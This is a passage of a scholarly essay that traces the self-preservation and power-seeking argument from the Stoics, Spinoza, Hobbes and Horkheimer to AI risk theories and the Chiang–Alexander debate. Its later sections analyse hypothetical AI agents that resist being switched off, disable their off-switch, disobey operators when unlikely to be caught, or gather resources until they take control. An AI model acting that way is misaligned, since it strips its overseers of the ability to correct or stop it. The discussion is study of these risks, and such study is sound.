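Hobbes's security argument survived best among writers on war. Herbert Butterfield, in his history lectures and essays, used "Hobbesian fear" for a situation in which each side arms out of fear of the other and cannot believe that the other is afraid of it. The political scientist John Herz described the same problem in 1950 and called it the security dilemma. Groups that want only to be safe gather power, which frightens their neighbours into gathering more and leaves the first groups less safe than before. Herz insisted that this does not depend on people being aggressive by nature.

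Butterfield's phrase makes the debt to Hobbes explicit. Herz used the saying that man is a wolf to man, which Hobbes had made famous in the dedication of *De Cive*, so a link to Hobbes is at least plausible. Later realists, who explain world politics by states' need for power, turned the argument into a general theory. John Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that states seek as much power as they can because no world government protects them and they cannot be sure what other states intend.

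Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) borrows from realism in international relations to explain why AI agents might seek power if they had to compete and nobody could guarantee their safety. Hobbes's security argument thus reached a book on AI through theorists of war. But the textbook appeared about sixteen years after Omohundro's talk, so this route cannot be the source of the original argument about AI power-seeking.

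## Sources of the self-preservation principle other than Hobbes

As Horkheimer acknowledged, the Italians Gerolamo Cardano and Bernardino Telesio held the principle of self-preservation before Hobbes, and they drew on ancient writers. The ancient versions resemble the modern ones more than one would expect if the principle were a bourgeois doctrine. The claim that people endlessly seek power has a separate history, because a creature can try to stay alive without wanting to rule anyone.

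### The first impulse of animals

The Stoics, a school of philosophers that began in Athens around 300 BC, held that an animal's first impulse is to preserve itself. According to the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius, the Stoic Chrysippus said that every animal holds dearest its own constitution and its awareness of it. The Stoics called this attachment *oikeiōsis*, which roughly means coming to regard something as one's own.

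The Stoics were arguing against the Epicureans, who thought that animals seek pleasure first. The Roman Stoic Seneca answered that a tortoise on its back feels no pain but struggles until it is on its feet again. He added that a child learning to walk keeps getting up although it hurts to fall.

The Stoics thought that people start out seeking self-preservation but, as their reason develops, come to care more about acting well than about staying alive. A wise person, in their view, will die for his country or friends. Cicero compares this change to a man who meets a stranger through a friend and ends up liking the stranger more than the friend. So when Horkheimer says that self-preservation became the highest good, he is describing a change from the Stoics.

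Angehrn (1999), in *Selbsterhaltung*, quotes Cicero's sentence that every living thing loves itself and works from birth to preserve itself, and treats it as the classic Stoic statement. Cicero gives the sentence to a speaker defending the ethics of Aristotle's school, so the idea was not only Stoic. In the early fifth century, more than a thousand years before Telesio and well before there was a European bourgeoisie, Augustine extended the idea to everything in nature. In the *City of God*, he says that all living things shrink from ceasing to exist, and that even lifeless bodies rise or sink to wherever they can keep their being.

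Jacobs (2010) argues in *The Ancient Notion of Self-Preservation in the Theories of Hobbes and Spinoza* that seventeenth-century readers could recognise self-preservation as a broadly Hellenistic doctrine, from the Greek schools that flourished after Aristotle. Printers had issued new editions of Cicero, Seneca and the Epicurean poet Lucretius. Justus Lipsius had revived Stoicism, and Hobbes's friend Pierre Gassendi was doing the same for Epicurus. The Epicureans also explained society as an agreement people make out of fear of one another, so Hobbes's contemporaries could have found much of his political theory in ancient books.

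### Telesio and Bacon

Telesio (1509–1588) explained nature by heat and cold acting on passive matter. He thought each tries to preserve itself, spread through matter and drive out the other, and that both must therefore be able to sense what helps or harms them. He also thought animals contain a fine, warm spirit that feels pleasure at what preserves it and pain at what threatens it. Ramelow (2018), in *Teleology and Transcendence*, notes that Telesio and his follower Tommaso Campanella explained even virtue as a means to self-preservation.

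Telesio's heat does not anticipate Hobbes's security argument, because it spreads by nature and not because its rival, cold, threatens it. In Hobbes's argument, people seek more power because others might take what they have. For example, Ruth grows more grain because Tom might rob her, and she would stop at 10 units if he moved away.

Another source was Francis Bacon, whom Hobbes served for a time as a secretary. Manzo (2016), in *The Ethics of Motion*, finds that the appetite for self-preservation is central to Bacon's natural philosophy. Bacon thought things also have a worthier appetite, to preserve the whole they belong to. He says a small piece of iron moves towards a magnet, but a large one falls to the earth "like a good patriot." Hobbes did not attribute either appetite to lifeless things, and he mocked the idea that stones care about their own preservation.

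### Spinoza's striving

Spinoza's *Ethics* (1677) contains the most rigorous version of the principle. The argument is in Part III:

1. Proposition 4: Only an external cause can destroy a thing, because the thing's definition states what it is and includes nothing that would cancel it.
2. Proposition 5: Things that can destroy each other cannot be parts of the same subject.
3. Proposition 6: Each thing, as far as it is in itself, strives to persevere in its being.
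4. Proposition 7: This striving is nothing but the actual essence of the thing.

Spinoza called the striving for self-preservation *conatus*. Hobbes used the same Latin word for the small beginning of a movement, so the shared term is poor evidence that they shared a doctrine.

The argument is weakest at the third step. If nothing in a thing would destroy it, it will last until something else does, but it may not resist an attack. A chalk circle, for example, contains nothing that would erase it, but it doesn't resist being wiped away. Spinoza answers that every particular thing expresses God's power, which is a reason only for people who accept his view of God.

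On Spinoza's account, a person strives to persevere because striving is what makes her the thing she is. She would do so even if she had never thought about the future or met anyone else. Hobbes's moderate man, by contrast, could stop seeking power if he felt sure of keeping what he has. Spinoza says that people who want something only one of them can have will try to keep it from each other, but he presents this as a result of their striving, not the reason for it.

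Spinoza also connects striving with power, since he thinks the mind tries to imagine whatever increases the body's power to act. But this power is a person's own capacity to act and understand. He says the highest good of people who follow reason is one that all of them can enjoy equally. For example, one person can learn geometry without making another less safe.

Spinoza is not a completely independent source, because he was 44 years younger than Hobbes and owned a copy of *De Cive*. But the wording of proposition 6 points to René Descartes, who in 1644 stated as a law of nature that each thing, as far as it is in itself, always remains in the same state. Proposition 6 and Descartes's law share the Latin phrase *quantum in se est* ("as far as it is in itself"), which is unusual enough to be good evidence of borrowing, and Spinoza had published an exposition of the book in which Descartes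 used it. Horkheimer and Adorno therefore took their maxim about self-preservation from a philosopher who owed at least part of his doctrine to Descartes rather than Hobbes.

### Whether the modern principle was new

In 1976 the philosopher Hans Ebeling published a German collection, *Subjektivität und Selbsterhaltung* ("Subjectivity and Self-Preservation"), in which Robert Spaemann, Hans Blumenberg and Dieter Henrich discussed how the modern principle of self-preservation differed from its predecessors. None of their answers was quite the same as the one Horkheimer had given forty years earlier.

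#### Spaemann: survival instead of fulfilment

Aristotle distinguished living from living well, and thought that people stay alive in order to live well. Spaemann held that modern thinkers reversed this and treated everything good in life as a means to survival. He called the change an "inversion of teleology," teleology being the explanation of things by their purposes. In Ramelow's account, Hobbes valued friends as added power and political life as protection. Spaemann objected that if survival is the final aim, nothing explains why anyone should want to survive.

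This agrees with much of what Horkheimer says in *Eclipse of Reason* about the loss of objective reason. Spaemann liked to borrow a phrase from Horkheimer and Adorno about subordinating life to the conditions of its preservation, and he called the resulting ethics bourgeois. But according to Ramelow, the first arguments against purposes in nature came from medieval theologians who left purposes only in the mind of God, where people could not discover them. If so, the change began before markets could have been its main cause.

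Hobbes fits Spaemann's description imperfectly. Angehrn points out that Hobbes calls self-preservation the first good rather than the highest, and allows that great pain can make death seem good. Hobbes's people, like Aristotle's, stay alive in order to live well, but Hobbes gave up the belief that living well is the same for everyone.

#### Blumenberg: persistence without help

Medieval theologians taught that God has to keep everything in existence from moment to moment. In a passage reproduced in Liber locorum communium's *The intolerability of the thought that man is preserved in being* (2019), Blumenberg says that this doctrine made nothingness almost the normal state of affairs, and so raised the question of why anything continues to exist, which the ancients had not asked.

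Blumenberg connected the modern idea of self-preservation with inertia. A moving body keeps moving until something stops it, so nobody needs to explain why it continues. In von Redecker's summary of Blumenberg, early modern thinkers similarly stopped regarding preservation as something God does to a creature and made it the individual's own task. Stoicism could not have supplied this idea, because the Stoics had asked a different question, which was what animals want. Augustine said that lifeless bodies keep their being, but he thought they depended on God for it.

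If Blumenberg is right, the modern principle of self-preservation answered a problem in theology, and Horkheimer was wrong to explain it by the situation of private owners. However, Blumenberg explains little about the pursuit of power. Inertia keeps a ball rolling at the same speed on a perfectly smooth floor, whereas Hobbes's people need more power than they had before.

Blumenberg also disagreed with Horkheimer and Adorno about whether the change was a misfortune. Plagne (2017), in *Hans Blumenberg's Anthropology of Instrumental Reason*, shows that Blumenberg thought humans had always needed tools because nature equipped them poorly. In modern times they recognised this and set out to master nature deliberately. Blumenberg called this programme self-assertion and distinguished it from mere biological survival. Two of his critics, Robert Pippin and Elizabeth Brient, replied that he had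 shown at most why people needed the new attitude, not that its consequences were good. This is a serious gap in any answer to Horkheimer, who complained mainly about the consequences.

#### Henrich: a self to preserve

Henrich thought an urge to stay in existence was too trivial to explain modern philosophy by itself. Andy German explains in *Speculari Aude* that Henrich joined it to self-consciousness, an idea he traced to the Stoics. Chrysippus had said that an animal is aware of itself before it wants anything else. Modern philosophers adopted this idea but dropped the Stoic belief that a divine reason runs through nature. On this view, Hobbes contributed only one of the two ideas.

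Henrich added that people who are aware of themselves also find that they did not create themselves and do not control what keeps them in existence, which is why they are concerned about their own preservation. The last person on earth would still have this concern, so it differs from Hobbes's fear of other people.

Horkheimer wrote that self-preservation lost its "self" when people could no longer plan their own lives. Henrich's account helps explain why that would matter, since it holds that self-preservation requires someone who is aware of being preserved. But Henrich, answering Martin Heidegger, rejected the view that modern self-consciousness is essentially a will to power. The same reply applies to Horkheimer and Adorno where they treat the modern self as a product of domination.

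### The desire for power before Hobbes

Augustine discussed both self-preservation and the desire for power, but did not derive either from the other. He thought God gave all creatures their love of existence. He traced the lust for domination, which he saw in Roman history, to pride, because a proud man wants to rule over his equals in God's place. He wrote that a city with this lust is itself dominated by it. A humble person could be free of it, however dangerous his neighbours were.

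Angehrn notes that Greek philosophers blamed *pleonexia*, wanting more than one's share, for the ruin of states. In the *Politics*, Aristotle says that some people pile up money without limit because they care about living and not about living well, and because their unlimited desires make them want unlimited means of satisfying them. This explanation contains much of the general-means argument. It also describes something like Spaemann's inversion, about two thousand years before the inversion was supposed to have happened, although Aristotle thought that these people were making a mistake.

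The security argument appears in Thucydides' history of the war between Athens and Sparta, which Hobbes published in English translation in 1629. Athenian envoys say that fear, honour and profit led their city to build an empire, and that it can no longer safely give the empire up. Later the general Alcibiades, urging the Athenians to invade Sicily, tells them that they can't choose where their empire will stop, because others may rule them if they do not rule others. The invasion was a disaster, so Thucydides gives his readers little reason to trust the argument.

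Niccolò Machiavelli came even closer to Hobbes in his *Discourses*, more than a century before *Leviathan*. In Book 1, chapter 5, he argues that people who already have a lot usually cause more trouble in a republic than people who want to gain something, because the fear of losing what they have gives them the same desires. He says men do not think their possessions are secure unless they are getting more from somebody else.

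The idea that insecurity makes people want more predates Hobbes, but Alcibiades applied it to an empire and Machiavelli to people with a lot to lose. Hobbes extended it to people of moderate wants, and his broad definition of power let him apply it to friends and reputation as well as possessions. While Machiavelli only reports how people feel about what they own, Hobbes argues that they are right to feel that way when there is no common power.

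Hobbes thought foresight was enough to make people seek power after power, without Augustine's pride or Aristotle's mistake. In *De Homine* (1658), in a passage Angehrn quotes, he says that man is made hungry even by future hunger.

### What later writers could have found elsewhere

Telesio and Spinoza could have been Horkheimer's sources for the doctrine that everything seeks to preserve itself, and Machiavelli his source for the security argument. Horkheimer's 1936 essay quotes the *Discourses* on how men do right only under compulsion. That passage is in Book 1, chapter 3, two chapters before the remark about holding possessions securely. This doesn't show that he used the remark, but none of his quotations comes as close to chapter 11 of *Leviathan*. Hobbes is harder to replace as a source for Horkheimer's discussion of obedience, because neither Telesio nor the Stoics taught that people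 should give up their own judgement to a sovereign.

The AI argument does not obviously derive from the older doctrine of self-preservation. Seneca's tortoise struggles to right itself for no further purpose, and Spinoza's things strive to persist because of what they are, but Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off only because it could not play chess afterwards. Aristotle's remark about unlimited desires and unlimited means is a closer precedent for the robot's interest in resources, though Omohundro started from modern economics.

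## The arguments compared premise by premise

Each of the three arguments connects self-preservation with an endless pursuit of something, which can make them look more alike than they are. None of these writers compared all three, so the table below is a reconstruction. The Horkheimer column describes how he thought people in bourgeois society behave, and he hoped this behavior would change. The AI column gives the basic argument, which considers one agent at a time.

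| Question | Hobbes | Horkheimer | AI argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are ends left open? | Yes, people call good whatever they desire | Only in appearance, because self-interest decides | Yes, almost any final goal will do |
| Is power a means to any end? | Yes | Reason is such a means, while power can become an end in itself | Yes, for most goals |
| Are rivals needed? | Not for wanting power, but for wanting ever more of it | Yes, people have to compete | No, though versions with several agents add them |
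| Is survival an end or a means? | Both | An end that crowds out the others | Only a means |
| What stops the pursuit? | Death, a sovereign, or having no dangerous rival left | A changed society | A goal the agent can fully meet, or costs that are too high |
| Who is the claim about? | All mankind | People in a particular society | Any goal-directed agent |

### Ends and means

Hobbes and the writers on AI agree most closely about ends and means. Both leave open what the agent wants but argue that it will have a use for power anyway. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which is close to Hobbes's "present means" to a future good. But a castaway who will never want to read gains no power from a crate of books under Hobbes's definition, while he gains some under theirs because the books would help with goals he might have had.

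Both arguments also depend on the agent caring about the future. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that cares only about its next reward. If rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, such an agent is as likely to choose an action that leaves few later options as one that leaves many. Hobbes's argument would also fail for a person like that, because he would have no reason to provide for the future.

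Horkheimer thought people only seemed free to choose their ends. In *The End of Reason*, he disputes the modern belief that choosing between liberty and obedience is a matter of personal preference. Only small, rich groups ever had much choice, he argues, and even they had none where the foundations of society were at stake. He says the great decisions of history differed in being "far-sighted or near-sighted, not in the nature of their ends." If he is right, an observer of European rulers doesn't need an argument that works for every goal, because he already knows that they want to keep their privileges, whereas a writer on AI needs one because he doesn't know what goals an AI will have.

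The difference over survival is clearest in a bargain where someone can achieve everything else he wants, but only by dying. Omohundro's chess robot would accept if its destruction led to more good chess than its survival. Hobbes's man would usually refuse, because he fears death itself as well as the ruin of his plans. Horkheimer's property owner might accept if the bargain protected his children's inheritance. De Maria (2021) describes Horkheimer's bourgeois individual as based on both self-preservation and sacrifice, a combination found in neither Hobbes's man nor the robot.

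### Taking the rival away

Two earlier examples help distinguish the security argument from the general-means argument. Ruth grows more than the 10 units of grain she needs because Tom can rob her if he gets ahead. The agent at the fork can go left to outcome A, or right to a choice between B and C.

If Tom moves away, the security argument no longer applies, and Ruth stops at 10. The general-means argument still applies without a rival. The agent at the fork never had one, and an observer who knows nothing about its goals should still expect it to turn right with probability 2/3. The basic AI argument therefore shares only the general-means argument with Hobbes.

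The comparison is slightly unfair, because the observer knows what Ruth wants but not what the agent wants. If he learned that the agent liked A best, he would expect it to turn left. Ruth can also face a similar choice when she is alone. Suppose one of her fields is good only for flax, the other will grow either wheat or beans, and she has time to work only one field. An observer who doesn't know her tastes should expect her to choose the second field with probability 2/3, as with the agent.

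Hobbes's people are unsure what they will want later because their desires change, and the theorems about AI leave out this uncertainty. Suppose Ruth has to choose a field now but will find out only at planting time how much she wants each crop. If her liking for each crop is independent of the others and equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the flax field, with its one crop, is worth 1/2 to her on average. The other field is worth 2/3, because she can plant whichever of its two crops she turns out to prefer. She will therefore always choose the second field, and would give up anything worth less than 1/6 to have it.

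The agents in the theorems know what they want, and Tarsney explicitly assumes they are certain their preferences won't change. A third of them turn left at the fork because they like A best, and the extra option on the right is worth nothing to them. Hobbes's people lack this certainty, so they have a stronger reason than the machines to keep their options open. This calculation is also a reconstruction, since Hobbes did not assign numbers to desires.

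Neither version produces "power after power." Ruth chooses the more useful field, plants it and doesn't need a third. The agent goes to B or C and stays there.

### Giving the agent a goal it can meet

Ruth can fully meet her goal of 10 units. The agent at the fork can have a similar goal if it judges each outcome as either good enough or not. If each outcome has an independent 1 in 2 chance of being good enough, the agent has a reason to turn right in 3 cases out of 8 and a reason to turn left in 1. In the other 4, both roads are equally good.

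If the agent is easier to please, so that each outcome has a 9 in 10 chance of being good enough, it will be indifferent about 89 per cent of the time. It will have a reason to turn right in about 10 per cent of cases and left in about 1 per cent, so the right-hand road still has an advantage, but one that rarely matters.

Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that a machine whose goal is to make a fixed number of paperclips can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly. If it has no other goal, it may keep using resources to check. The machine looks like Hobbes's man who "cannot assure" what he has, except that it has no rival.

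Unlike Ruth's precautions, the machine's checks reduce the risk they are meant to address. Suppose the machine starts with a 1 in 10 chance of having miscounted, and each recount makes an error ten times less likely. If success is worth 1 and each recount lowers the payoff by 0.001, the first recount gains 0.09 and the second gains 0.009. The third would gain only 0.0009, which is less than the recount takes away. If recounting didn't lower the payoff, the machine would never have a reason to stop, but even a small penalty for wasting electricity would be enough to stop it. Ruth's situation is different because Tom responds to her precautions. After she grows two more units, he grows two more, and she is in as much danger as before.

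If a rival threatens to take what the agent has, even an agent that has met its goal has a reason to want more power. The possibilities are:

| | Alone | With a rival who can take what one has |
|---|---|---|
| A goal one can fully meet | Gets enough and stops | Keeps seeking more in order to be safe |
| A goal that more resources always serve better | Keeps seeking more in order to use it | Keeps seeking more for both reasons |

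Hobbes's moderate man is in the upper right of the table. Bostrom's machine that calculates the digits of pi would be in the lower left if it had no rivals. Both pursue power without end, the man because of his neighbours and the machine because pi has no last digit. The general-means argument can therefore explain an endless pursuit of power even when there are no rivals, but only for agents whose goals have no limit. Hobbes needed rivals in his argument because he wanted to explain why people with limited goals also keep seeking power.

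#### Where the rival comes back

Writers on AI come back to the security argument as soon as they consider more than one agent. A machine that has reached outcome B and wants only to stay there has a reason to seek power if its operators may switch it off or give it a new goal. The operators are then in Tom's position, and if they fear the machine, they also have a reason to act first.

In "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that humans and AI systems with incompatible goals would by default face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. They propose letting AI systems own property and make contracts, so that both sides have more to gain from peace. Their argument is closer to Hobbes's security argument than anything in Omohundro's list of drives, and their remedy,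 like Hobbes's, depends on law.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents will gather resources at others' expense, which is close to Hobbes's argument. But their model doesn't include his premise that one agent's gains make another less safe, which would support the conjecture.

Tarsney's result predicts less in a world of many competing powers, but the security argument is most useful there, provided nobody keeps the peace. Hobbes would accept that seeking power in such a world is risky, but he thought not seeking it was even riskier. A full argument that AI agents will seek power might therefore have to explain a dominant machine's behavior by power's general usefulness, and the behavior of a machine among equals by insecurity.

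### What ends the pursuit

Ruth stores extra grain only because she fears theft, so she has no use for it once Hobbes's sovereign punishes thieves. The pi machine would still have a use for more computers under the same sovereign. If he stopped it from stealing them, it would try to buy them. A sovereign removes the motive for seeking power only when that motive is insecurity. Anyone else has to be deterred by the threat of punishment, like the agent in the earlier example, which might disobey its operators if they were unlikely to catch it.

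Hobbes also assumed that no subject could match the sovereign, because he thought people were nearly equal and even the strongest has to sleep. Many writers on AI risk worry about a machine that is far stronger than everyone else. No sovereign could restrain such a machine, and it would also have a better chance than any of Hobbes's people of becoming safe from everyone else.

At that point the security argument would no longer apply, but the general-means argument still might. A machine with a goal it could fully meet might then stop, though by then it could already have taken control from everyone else. The pi machine would keep collecting matter. Safety also requires much less than absolute power in Tarsney's sense. Ruth would be perfectly safe behind a wall that nobody could climb, even if she could do nothing outside it.

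Horkheimer's remedy was a society in which people no longer had to compete to survive. Such a society would help Ruth as much as a magistrate would, and would also protect her from rivals who ruin people legally. But the agent at the fork doesn't live in a society, so no social change would affect it.

Hobbes thought the pursuit of power ends at death because desire ends then too. In the AI argument, being switched off would also end the pursuit, but the machine may try to disable the switch. Giving the machine a goal it can meet, or making it indifferent to being switched off, would remove its reason for resisting. Nobody can change Hobbes's people in the same way, because they have their desires before any government exists.

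### Using an argument and explaining it

Hobbes and the writers on AI assert that agents have a reason to seek power, while Horkheimer explains why people in a certain kind of society would believe this. In his 1936 essay, translated as *Egoism and Freedom Movements*, he writes that the "isolated individual is not the same as human beings in general," although early modern theories of human nature equated the two. Hobbes took nearly the opposite view. *Escaping the State of Nature* quotes David Gauthier's summary of it, that "individual human beings not only can, but must, be understood apart from society."

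Horkheimer limited some of his claims about self-interest to a particular historical period, whereas Hobbes meant his laws of nature to hold in every era. In a passage quoted on the Telos Press blog, Horkheimer calls economic advantage the natural law of individual life "in this era."

Horkheimer also gives examples of people who don't put self-preservation first. In *The End of Reason*, he says that lovers protect neither themselves nor their community, and he compares couples the Nazis punished under their race laws to Romeo and Juliet. He adds that even one "unreasonable" person who refuses to adapt shows that a system of radical self-preservation is not absolute.

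These examples are good evidence against the claim that everyone puts survival first, but they don't count against the general-means argument, because people who value something above survival still need means to get it. Romeo, for example, was willing to die for Juliet, but he still needed a rope ladder and a friar's help to be with her.

Whether Horkheimer could have inherited Hobbes's argument therefore depends on what "inherit" means. One test is whether the later writer's position would fail if the argument were wrong. The AI argument would fail if power were not useful for most goals. By this test, Horkheimer did not inherit Hobbes's argument, even if he learned it from Hobbes, because most of his account would survive if the argument were wrong. He would then have even more reason to ask why intelligent people had believed it.

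Horkheimer himself asserts one part of the reasoning, that free competition makes people hostile because they have to be hostile to survive it. This is something like the security argument, limited to a particular kind of society. If he got this part from Hobbes, it is fair to say he inherited it, though he could also have got it from Marx. The word "inherit" fits badly for the doctrine that self-preservation is a law of nature, because he discusses that doctrine in order to explain and then reject it.

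### Whether the AI argument projects capitalism onto machines

Horkheimer's explanation suggests an objection to the AI argument. He died in 1973 and did not make the objection himself, so this version is a reconstruction:

1. In a competitive society, people have to look after their own interests and gather resources.
2. People who grow up there come to think that any rational agent would behave like this.
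3. When they imagine an intelligent machine, they remove its human body and emotions but keep this idea of how an agent behaves.
4. They then conclude that the machine will protect itself and gather resources, and mistake a fact about their own society for a discovery about agents.

#### Chiang's version

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar objection, aimed at the technology industry, in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He starts with Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that decides to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang says every technology start-up would like to do what this machine does, growing exponentially and destroying its competitors until it has a monopoly. He thinks technologists find the story plausible because they already work for organisations that behave this way and cannot conceive of "moderation as a virtue."

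Chiang asks why a machine clever enough to solve problems no human could would never consider whether its plan was a good idea. He answers that corporations don't do this either. The people who run them could, but capitalism wears down that ability by requiring them to replace their own judgement of what is good with "whatever the market decides." He accepts that the people who fear AI are probably sincere, but says this doesn't mean the threat is real.

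Chiang's complaint about judgement is close to Horkheimer's complaint about instrumental reason, though Chiang's essay doesn't mention Horkheimer. Both writers describe people who have become very good at reaching goals and have stopped asking whether the goals are worth reaching.

#### The reply about resemblance

In the Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander accepts the resemblance but denies that it counts against the risk. He expects corporations and superintelligent machines to be alike in some ways because both would be non-human optimisers. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he says, but nobody would conclude from this that such plants will never exist.

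He also thinks that stories about projection are too easy to invent. As an example, he makes up the story that nuclear physicists believed in chain reactions because their own careers were chain reactions, which began with harmless experiments and ended with an atomic bomb.

Alexander is right that the resemblance doesn't refute the argument, and it may even support the argument a little. His example is Facebook, whose employees know that people value their friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. If an organisation of ordinary people can ignore something they all care about, a machine could plausibly do so too.

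He is less convincing about the history. He points out that the theory came from Bostrom, at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago, and that philosophers and scientists endorsed it before any Silicon Valley billionaires did. This answers Chiang, who blamed Silicon Valley, but not the broader objection. Oxford and Chicago are in market societies too, and Omohundro took his model of a rational agent from economics. A better reply is that, long before modern capitalism, Aristotle came close to the general-means argument and Thucydides recorded the security argument.

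Some of Alexander's readers thought he had misunderstood Chiang, whose essay was mainly about the dangers of capitalism. But Chiang does give one direct reason to doubt the risk, which is that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that one could as easily imagine a kind genie, or a mathematician who does nothing but prove theorems. The mathematician example weakens his point, because Minsky's dangerous machine was also a mathematician. A machine built to prove as many theorems as possible could always use another computer, even if its goal has nothing to do with money.

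Chiang's point about stepping back is harder to answer. Bostrom would say that a machine that stepped back would still judge its plan by its only goal, and so would approve it. Chiang assumes that a superintelligent machine ought to realise that covering the planet in strawberry fields isn't in anyone's interest, including its own. This requires that reason can judge final goals, as Horkheimer's objective reason does. Chiang and Bostrom therefore disagree partly about what intelligence includes, and that disagreement would remain without capitalism.

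#### The reply from the theorems

Turner and colleagues were partly answering researchers who thought that fears about AI came from treating machines like people. They argue that the tendency to seek power arises from symmetries in the agent's environment, "not from anthropomorphism." They don't mention greed, fear, money or property in their proof. They compare the result with convergent evolution, such as flight evolving separately in different animals, and with a branch of economics that studies which paths of accumulation tend to be best.

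The agents that Turner and colleagues describe also don't behave much like Chiang's start-ups. In one example, a robot crosses a room with a vase in it. Under most reward functions, the robot has a reason not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it would leave fewer options. Keeping options open can therefore mean preserving things, at least until the agent chooses an option.

#### A rejoinder about the kind of agent

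A defender of Chiang could answer that the models average over goals but not over kinds of agent. They still contain a single agent that tries to get as much as possible of whatever it wants and never changes what it wants. Tarsney calls the assumption that the agent maximises expected utility "undeniably a substantive assumption," though he points out that it doesn't restrict the agent's final goals. On this view, the models contain the competitive individual without specifying what he is competing for.

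This reply is a reconstruction too. Thorstad makes the closest published argument, which doesn't mention capitalism. He says money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

The model doesn't assume competition, since its only agent has nobody to compete with. That agent need not be selfish, or even an individual. For example, a monastery whose monks own everything in common and want to feed the poor will find a full barn more useful than an empty one.

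The premise that the agent maximises matters more. An agent that settles for a good enough outcome will often be indifferent between the two roads, as the earlier calculation showed. Chiang's remark about moderation is fair here, because a theorist who considers only maximisers leaves out such agents. Turner and Tadepalli's extension to imperfect choosers doesn't answer this objection, because an agent can choose imperfectly and still always want more.

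Fixed preferences can weaken or strengthen an agent's reason to keep its options open. Ruth had a stronger reason to keep hers open when she didn't know what she would want later. But if she could learn to enjoy whatever her field produced, as a Stoic might advise, the field that grows only flax would be good enough. Tarsney's agents can't adapt in this way because their preferences are fixed.

The objection therefore does little to weaken the claim that power is useful for most goals, which is true for monks as well as merchants. It is more effective against the claim that agents will pursue power at the expense of everything else. That claim depends on agents having few other concerns and never being satisfied, and nobody can show by counting goals that real machines will be like this.

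Capitalism could still be relevant, because companies build the machines. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang later said that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about "how capitalism will use technology." A company that trained its systems almost solely to earn as much money as possible might well produce the single-minded agent he had described in 2017. The machine's resemblance to the company would then come from its training, not from the imagination of the people who feared it.
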